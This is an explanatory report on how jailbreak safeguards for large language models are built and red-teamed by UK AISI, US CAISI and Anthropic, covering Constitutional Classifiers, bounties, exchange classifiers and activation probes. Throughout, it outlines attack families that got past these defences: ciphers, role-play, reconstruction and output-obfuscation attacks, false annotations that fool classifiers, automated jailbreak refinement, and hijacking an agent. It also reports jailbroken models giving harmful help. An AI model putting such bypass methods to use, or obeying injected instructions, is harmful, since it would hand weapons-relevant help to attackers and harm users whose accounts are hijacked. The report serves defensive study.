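# Jailbreak defences for large language models built and tested with government evaluators

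## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the government bodies that test them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learns from a huge amount of text, and some of what it learns could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests and build further defences around the models to catch misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. Since 2024 two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have red-teamed these defences, which means attacking them with the developers' permission to find weaknesses, and have reported what they found.

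Many jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next, so the person who found one has to start again with each new request. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. There is no standard definition of "most". Each developer or tester sets its own threshold, so a claim that a system has no known universal jailbreak means little unless the threshold is given.

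A universal jailbreak helps someone trying to build a weapon far more than it helps a prankster, who needs only one embarrassing reply. Building a weapon takes many steps, a mistake at any of them can ruin the project, and the builder will have follow-up questions when something goes wrong. With jailbreaks that each work on only one question, the builder has to beat the safeguards dozens of times, and every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work. It also spreads easily, because people with no skill can copy it once a skilled person has found it.

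In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim of a third party, who hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows those instructions as if they were legitimate. CyberScoop, in *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, reported both kinds of attack among the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in September 2025. US government testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the testers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Training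 the model to refuse every question about pathogens would not have prevented this attack, because it targeted the user's logged-in accounts and did not require the model to provide dangerous information.

### One request and four layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a step in making a biological weapon. Anything that keeps the user from getting a useful answer is a safeguard, and a well-defended service has several.

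The oldest safeguard is trained into the model. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until refusal becomes its usual response. OpenAI (2024) described a more elaborate version in the system card for its o1 model (a system card is the document on risks and tests that a developer publishes with a model). o1 reasons about OpenAI's safety policies before it answers a doubtful prompt. Trained refusal can use the whole conversation and everything the model has learned about the subject. Its weakness is that the attacker writes directly to the model that decides whether to refuse. If the wording hides the purpose of the request, the refusal fails and the same model writes the answer. The model also has no way to check who the user is.

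An input classifier is a separate model that reads the user's prompt and decides whether to block it. Because it only classifies prompts and doesn't converse with the user, a story that works on the chatbot is less likely to work on it. It can catch openly harmful requests and prompts that resemble known jailbreaks. But it has no access to the chatbot's reply, so it misses harmful requests that are disguised well enough to make the prompt look harmless.

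The output classifier reads what the model writes and can stop a reply partway through. Disguising the question helps an attacker less here, because a useful answer must still contain the dangerous content in some form. But a classifier that reads only the output often can't tell whether a paragraph on ordinary laboratory technique is homework help or part of a weapons project, because it lacks the context. It can also miss dangerous content written in an unusual form.

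Account enforcement works over days or weeks. The developer counts how often each account triggers the classifiers and restricts or bans those with too many flags. This is the only layer that tracks behaviour across conversations, which helps identify attackers because they tend to fail many times before they succeed. However, a ban may come after the attacker has already got an answer, and a banned user can try to open a new account. Enforcement also relies on flags from the other layers, so it misses attacks that no classifier detects.

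All four layers sometimes block harmless requests, and each such mistake is called a false positive. A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from students, nurses and security engineers. If a service received a million harmless biology questions a day and its classifier wrongly blocked one in a hundred, ten thousand legitimate requests would fail every day, very likely far more than the number of real attacks. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. Any developer can stop most jailbreaks by blocking nearly every request, so a figure for blocked attacks is hard to interpret without the false positives beside it.

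### The two institutes

Both institutes date from November 2023, the month Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British one began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its own progress report. They include specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make trained models fail. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says these specialists work closely with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards.

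The American body has had three names. It started in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*, as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became CAISI, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* points out that the change dropped "safety" from the name. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* names as the co-author of a federal document of 16 October. The likely reason is an executive order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*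 (Compton, 2026). The developers' 2025 accounts of joint testing use the name CAISI.

The US centre for AI safety is small, with funding of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report also said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, a bill to write the centre into law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

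The US body can borrow some of the staff it lacks from other agencies. For the 2024 test of o1, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists helpers from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on cybersecurity, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. Access to these specialists is probably the best argument for having governments do the work, since plenty of private firms can break a chatbot. Anthropic, quoted by CyberScoop, says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who would attack, and how), which becomes useful when they pair it with machine learning skill.

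Neither body licenses models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, help for industry in writing voluntary standards, and evaluations focused on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and a developer can decline. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

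### What testers get that attackers do not

Government testers often have privileged access, meaning information or settings unavailable to ordinary attackers, who see little more than a chatbot's refusal. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance, use of its internal safety monitoring models, and models without guardrails. Burges Salmon adds that UK AISI was also given the safety monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning the monitor writes out before its verdict. In other tests, developers have supplied live classifier scores or accounts exempt from bans.

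Testers are given this access to save time, since they have only weeks to find weaknesses that attackers can look for as long as the model is on the market. A tester who can see a classifier's score after each attempt can find in days a weakness that an outsider would have to search for without that feedback. However, a jailbreak found with inside information may be out of reach for an ordinary attacker, and a test on accounts exempt from bans doesn't measure account enforcement. If well-informed testers try hard and still fail, that is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if outsiders fail.

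The models without guardrails, called helpful-only models, are versions that have not been trained to refuse. Testers use them mainly for comparison and scoring. Some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that it complies but writes nonsense, which testers can detect by comparing its output with the helpful-only version's. A helpful-only model also lets testers see what the classifiers catch on their own, because the model doesn't refuse requests first.

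### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024 and found their safeguards vulnerable to "even basic" jailbreaks. That autumn, UK AISI and US AISI got access to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) has a full section on safeguards.

The British testers had used a publicly known strategy to write an attack prompt against the previous version of the model, and they ran the same prompt on the new version. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and from a private set on criminal activity that the testers had developed in consultation with the Home Office. They counted a request as successful if the model gave relevant help.

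| Test set | Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success on one attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Previous | 98.7% | not given |
| HarmBench | Upgraded | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| Criminal activity | Previous | 97.1% | not given |
| Criminal activity | Upgraded | 71.8% | 85.3% |

The testers warned against reading the drop between versions as progress, because an attack tuned on one model often works less well on another for reasons unrelated to better safeguards. Their other attacks gave mixed results. One public method's success rate rose from 25.0% to 35.7% on a single attempt, while another's fell from 53% to 19% within twenty attempts in an exploratory trial. The difference between one attempt and five is more informative. A service that ignores failed attempts effectively gives attackers the higher success rate, which is the practical case for account enforcement.

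The attack barely reduced the model's competence. On harmless graduate-level science questions, the upgraded model scored 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. When the British team had the model act as an agent, using software tools over several steps, one simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

The American team ran four attacks, with little or no modification, and had another language model grade each reply from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help). With no attack, 98% of the replies scored 1. Under each attack, at least half scored 4 or more. A 4 required comprehensive, accurate detail on all major aspects of the request.

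These numbers have limits. The British judge model scored compliance but did not check whether the answers were correct. The American team calibrated its grader against only 50 hand-graded replies. HarmBench requests also do not closely resemble a realistic weapons project. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* specifies that the testers circumvented the "built-in version" of the safeguards, so the results mostly concern trained refusal and reveal very little about account enforcement or other outside measures. The institutes also cautioned against treating their findings as a verdict on whether the model was fit for release. Still, the results clearly show that trained refusal could not stop a determined person in late 2024, and the testers had barely needed to adapt their attacks.

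In the companion test from December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) measured the abilities of OpenAI's o1 in biology, cyber tasks, and software and AI development. They tested an early version without the full set of protections that OpenAI planned for release and reported no safeguard findings, so the test is not evidence for or against o1's resistance to jailbreaks.

By 2025 both institutes were attacking dedicated classifiers as well as refusals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that each evaluated several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop that in his experience commercial models get harder to jailbreak with each release. But attackers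 have improved too, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

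## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and what government testers found

The 2024 tests showed that trained refusal could do little against a determined attacker. Anthropic's researchers tried training the model harder on known attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. So they left the chatbot's own training alone and added one classifier to check its inputs and another to check its outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built this system and how it performed in its first tests. The system only blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and leaves other kinds of misuse to the chatbot's refusals.

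### From a written list to a filter

A classifier's constitution is a list, in ordinary English, of content to block and content to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the agents on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, as well as ways to evade controls on such chemicals. The list of allowed content is far longer. It includes school chemistry and cleaning products, but also harmful content such as phishing scams and fake IDs, because a classifier for chemical weapons is not meant to block them.

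The allowed half improves security as well as convenience. Adding training examples based on it improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that has seen many examples of harmless chemistry can identify dangerous chemistry more precisely.

A helpful-only model turns the list into training data by writing requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. For the first version, they also had a helpful-only model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supplied more harmless requests, so the team didn't need to take them from customers' conversations.

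Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier assesses the prompt as a whole. It blocks dangerous requests, as well as attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot or to get an answer that makes sense only to someone who has seen the question. The output classifier receives only the answer, so it would be unlikely to catch such a reply.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, because a chatbot shows users its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. To train the classifier, the researchers label each full answer as harmful or harmless, then penalise the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and that label. A second term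 in the penalty trains it on ordinary next-token prediction to keep it from fitting the examples too closely.

There was a choice to make about which number should count as the estimate. The score at the current token is easy to train on. But the system can't take back a decision to stop, so in live use the number that matters is the highest score so far. Training on that number alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then teaches the classifier anything. The researchers blended the two:

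estimate = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A filter like this could still stop an answer too late, after the user has read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by taking about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cutting each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. Another language model judged that only 117 of the shortened answers, 1.17% of the attempts, already contained harmful information.

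### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first had outsiders test a prototype through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws) run with the company HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 became active participants, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their submitted answers had passed and let them try once more.

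An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a helpful-only model. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a checklist of the points that helpful-only answers usually contain. A single method counted as a universal jailbreak only if it got passing answers to all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as a helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and base their figure of "over 3,000" hours on the low end. The estimate relies on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

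One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was the software around the classifier, which kept delivering up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer. This would have happened even with a perfect classifier, which is a good reason to test the whole service and not just the model inside it.

In most of the high-scoring reports, attackers either reworded questions to look harmless or drew out very long answers that happened to match points on the rubric. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores indicate. The claim is believable because they read a number of the answers by hand and print examples. However, Anthropic is downgrading attacks on its own product, and the researchers admit that the rubric could err in either direction.

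The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) made a more basic complaint about the design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a method that beat only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. The prototype had such gaps. Participants got a passing answer to the easiest question in over 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. Anthropic's implicit reply is that the attacker is a novice who needs reliable help throughout a long project. That seems right for long projects, but it is much less reassuring if one or two good answers would be enough. Anthropic concedes in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protection is weaker in that case.

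The prototype's biggest problem was false positives. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for a commercial product.

### The version that could be deployed

Anthropic then built classifiers that customers might tolerate. It trained them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, using more training data, a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It dropped machine-invented attacks from the training data because the harmless examples that came with them were close enough to the forbidden categories to confuse the classifier. The new classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose refusals the two institutes had bypassed that autumn.

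This time, programs generated the attacks, combining known jailbreak techniques, translations, ciphers and rewordings into about 10,000 prompts aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions. The researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, since those would have made the defence look better than it was. They also built 5,681 prompts from techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, and a grading model confirmed that it addressed the question. This threshold was easier to meet than the bounty's, which required half.

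The attack success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic gives these rates for the 10,000 prompts, while Sharma and colleagues describe them as results on attacks held out of training, so it isn't clear exactly which prompts they cover. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

The classifiers had much smaller drawbacks than the prototype. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. They also added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer. Sharma and colleagues calculated the added cost from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of real conversations. They assumed an efficient set-up, so a live service could cost more.

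The average refusal rate understates how often harmless chemistry questions are refused. In a set of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% on MMLU, an easier test. A working chemist might run into this filter every day, though most users would never notice it. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

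The 4,720 hours of human effort belong to the prototype and can't simply be credited to its successor. The successor was a smaller model with different thresholds and a different list, and none of the 183 participants had tried to break it. Sharma and colleagues did the next best thing and replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against several set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
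| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Normal model with trained refusals | about 14% |
| Normal model with input classifier | 2% |
| Normal model with both prototype classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, most likely because participants had distorted the questions to get them past the filter. Adding trained refusals barely helped, so nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers, mostly the input classifier. When the researchers applied the improved method to the bounty's CBRN list, it did even better on these prompts and refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

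That last result is weaker than it looks, because the participants had tailored their prompts to the prototype, and people attacking the new system would have adapted theirs to it. UK AISI and US AISI had given the same warning in 2024, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the problem too. Only a test with new attackers could show how well the new system resists attacks designed for it.

### A week open to anyone

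From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions, one per level, and an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough. On the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

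In all, 13,960 people tried the challenge. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, The Decoder reported, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed them all but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic had finished its review and counted four participants who had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It judged another participant's jailbreak borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the jailbreak substantially for some others. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

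The methods that worked best were ciphers and encodings, role-play, innocent-looking substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. Most of these are old techniques, and the training data was supposed to cover several of them. So a classifier trained on a family of attacks can still miss a skilled person's variation on it.

Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, participants still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A person trying to build a weapon would get no such feedback and could only find out whether an answer was right by trying it, which is slow and dangerous.

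Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on what it found. It later tested how well retraining works, using about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's bounty. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half of the prompts and trained a classifier on those variations. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although putting one into service could take days. Retraining also raised the rate of wrong blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A company that retrained often and carelessly could end up wrongly blocking as many requests as the prototype did.

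Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers they obtain worse. The challenge partly supports this. On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers scored lower on the rubric than helpful-only answers (6.0 against 9.6 on the sixth, for example). On the second question they scored higher, 4.8 against 4.4, which doesn't fit Anthropic's statement that helpful-only scores were consistently much higher. As Anthropic points out, participants moved to the next level as soon as they passed, so their scores don't show how much better they could have done by continuing.

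Still, the challenge is better evidence than the automated test, because people were attacking the system directly. Breaking it took skill and about a week of work, whereas the institutes had broken the unguarded model with a public method they changed only slightly. That is a large improvement, but one success in a week, among a few hundred capable people, was enough to produce something that others might copy.

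### Claude Opus 4 and its new classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons, or for which it can't rule this out. Constitutional Classifiers were now in use in a product, backed by slower monitoring after the fact, a standing bug bounty and a vetting process for customers who need the filters off.

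Anthropic made the production classifiers smaller than those in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false positives, so it warned that they might be less robust than the challenge suggested. In its own tests, the release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 jailbreak variations on 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from the old bounty that had drawn out detailed answers, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. But these tests again used replayed attacks and known techniques, with the same bias in favour of the newer system. Human testers, including those in the bounty, had also found what Anthropic called a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had remedies for all of them.

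### Government testers with the scores in view

UK AISI was involved before any of this became public. Sharma and colleagues thank it and the security firms Haize Labs and Gray Swan for red-teaming prototypes. By the time of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, UK AISI and CAISI had far more help than the bounty hunters had received, and they kept testing after deployment.

In its September 2025 account, Anthropic describes the help it gave the testers. They got early versions of the safeguards and a range of set-ups, from an unprotected model to a fully protected one, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then work up through stronger defences. They saw the architecture, a record of known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. They also saw the classifiers' scores in real time and, during critical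 phases, were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic lists five kinds of weakness that they found:

| Kind of weakness | What the testers found | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | False annotations could get text past early classifiers | Patch |
| Encoded exchanges | A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the standard detection methods | Rebuilt architecture |
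| Ciphers | Ciphers and character substitutions could disguise harmful requests | Better detection of disguised requests |
| Obfuscated inputs and outputs | Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Targeted improvements to the filters |
| Automated refinement | A system that improves attacks step by step turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Work still under way in September 2025 |

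In this kind of prompt injection, the user attacks the classifier. A classifier built from a language model has to read the text it is judging, so false statements in that text can change its decision. This weakness comes from the same flexibility that lets the classifier recognise paraphrases and foreign languages.

The list overlaps heavily with what worked in the public challenge. Ciphers and prompt injection appear in both, months apart. This suggests that each fix covers the disguises people have already tried but can miss new ones. It doesn't prove that Anthropic failed to fix the problem after February, because some of the testing was on early versions.

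Automated refinement is the most worrying finding. Breaking the classifiers in February took a skilled person dozens of hours. A program that can improve a mediocre jailbreak could cut that time sharply, and Anthropic reported no completed fix. How much this matters outside a government laboratory depends on whether the program relied on classifier scores that only the testers could see, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

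Three of the five entries involve universal jailbreaks, whereas bounty hunters found none against the prototype. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the government testers had better information and attacked other versions of the classifiers, which had to let far more traffic through. Still, bounty hunters' failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that a system is secure, since people with more access kept finding vulnerabilities.

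Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses were. Anthropic doesn't give bypass rates from before or after its fixes, or say how long the testers needed. It defined how many questions a universal jailbreak had to answer for the bounty and the challenge, but not for the government testing. It also doesn't link any weakness to a particular institute, model or classifier version. Withholding some details is sensible because they would help attackers, but a success rate on a private set of questions would reveal very little.

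The institutes have added almost nothing on these points. AISI confirmed that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. There is good reason to believe that the testing happened and that Anthropic changed its defences because of it. The only evidence of how well the changed defences worked is Anthropic's own account, which gives no figure.

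The timing of the tests also mattered, because testers who see a safeguard before launch can still influence how the developer builds it. eWeek points out that AISI lost that chance with Claude Mythos 5.1.

The encoded-exchange jailbreak had the largest effect, because it led Anthropic to restructure its whole safeguard architecture. CyberScoop attributed that decision to the jailbreak's severity, but Anthropic's explanation is that a patch would have fixed one exploit and left the underlying class of weakness in place. An obvious candidate for that weakness is that the original design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and neither checked how the two fit together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier reads the whole exchange, and the rebuilt system is probably an early form of it.

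## Constitutional Classifiers++: filters that read the whole exchange

Attackers could get past Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers with exchanges whose harm was clear only when the prompt and answer were read together. The input classifier had to decide before the answer existed, and the output classifier received only the answer. For example, a user could get a chatbot to refer to dangerous chemicals by the names of food flavourings. The answer would then read like a cooking tip, and the output classifier would have no grounds to stop it.

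In the January 2026 paper on the redesign, Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past the old system. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments inside a longer text and rely on the chatbot to reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the request in one piece. Output obfuscation attacks get the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes no sense without the prompt. Better training could teach an output classifier to recognise some disguises, such as standard text encodings, but it is much less useful when the key to the code is in the prompt, which the classifier never receives.

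These attacks also make the chatbot less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. The attack that the institutes used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had almost no effect on that model's competence, so classifiers probably help even when they fail, by forcing attackers to use disguises that make the answers worse. Anthropic can't count on this, though, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could design another that reduces competence less.

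### One classifier for both sides

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt on its own, as the input classifier did. Then, as the chatbot writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. The system stores and reuses its earlier computation to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch. Code words in the answer are easier to recognise alongside the prompt that introduced them. The classifier can often detect fragmented requests once the answer begins, because the chatbot tends to reassemble them in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data.

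Anthropic's standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well on whole exchanges without any special training, so Anthropic used it alone and dropped the output classifier. This increased the compute needed for filtering by 50%, because the output classifier was a smaller model.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them, this time with eight forbidden CBRN questions. As in the first bounty, an answer passed if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, less than half as many per attempt. Four of the 13 got passing answers to all eight questions, after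 an average of 27 hours' work. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours' work.

In this comparison, the old design guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. That difference probably matters little, because Anthropic's earlier tests had shown that the classifiers provide nearly all of the protection. The bigger problem is that two high-risk vulnerabilities is a very small count. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, 226,000 attempts would produce about four on average, but two or fewer would still turn up by chance about a fifth of the time. The case for the exchange classifier depends at least as much on the reasoning behind it as on this result.

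### A cheap check before an expensive one

Paying 50% more to filter every conversation is a poor bargain when almost all of them are harmless. Anthropic's answer was to screen everything with a small classifier and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The average cost per exchange is then:

average cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

In Anthropic's version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the first check takes 1 unit of compute and the second takes 3, the average is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 units for running the second classifier on everything. The first check accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

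When the first classifier wrongly flags a chemistry student's exchange, the exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection. Missed attacks are more serious than false alarms at this stage, because an exchange that passes the first check never reaches the better classifier.

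The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. The updated second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and running on more efficient software, would have cut costs by a factor of 3 by itself. The cheap first check accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

### Scoring the model's own activations

The first check became almost free when Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to work out the next token. These numbers carry information about the meaning of the text, and the model has to compute them anyway. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post that accompanied the paper, compares them to "gut intuitions". The probe itself is much plainer than that suggests.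 It multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. Anthropic's probe uses the activations from all layers of the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would use about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, would use about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

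Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one odd word could stop a harmless answer. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the score over the latest 16 tokens. If fifteen of them score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the text still counts as harmless. An answer needs a run of suspicious tokens before the average rises. On the live service a running average does the same job more conveniently, because the system has to remember only one number:

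new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the average responds to new text.

A second difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same innocent chemistry question before one of them turns to weapons. That conversation is labelled "harmful" from its first token, so ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, even though there is nothing wrong with it.

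Anthropic's solution is to weight the penalty for the probe's mistakes on each token in proportion to e^(average score), so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty and learn from the part where the harm appears. The same rule heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations, which suits a live service where a single flag ends the answer. This method worked better than the blend of current and highest scores that Anthropic had used to train its first output classifier.

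Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks it had not used for training. With all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the small first-stage classifier's and close to the larger one's. The test favoured the defence because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged the exchange at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and because they cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

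### Why a probe and a text classifier work better together

Averaging two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic's two text classifiers tended to miss the same attacks, so combining them helped only modestly. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger text classifier's, and averaging those two gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure its performance, which usually makes results look better than they are, but an equal-weight average did almost as well.

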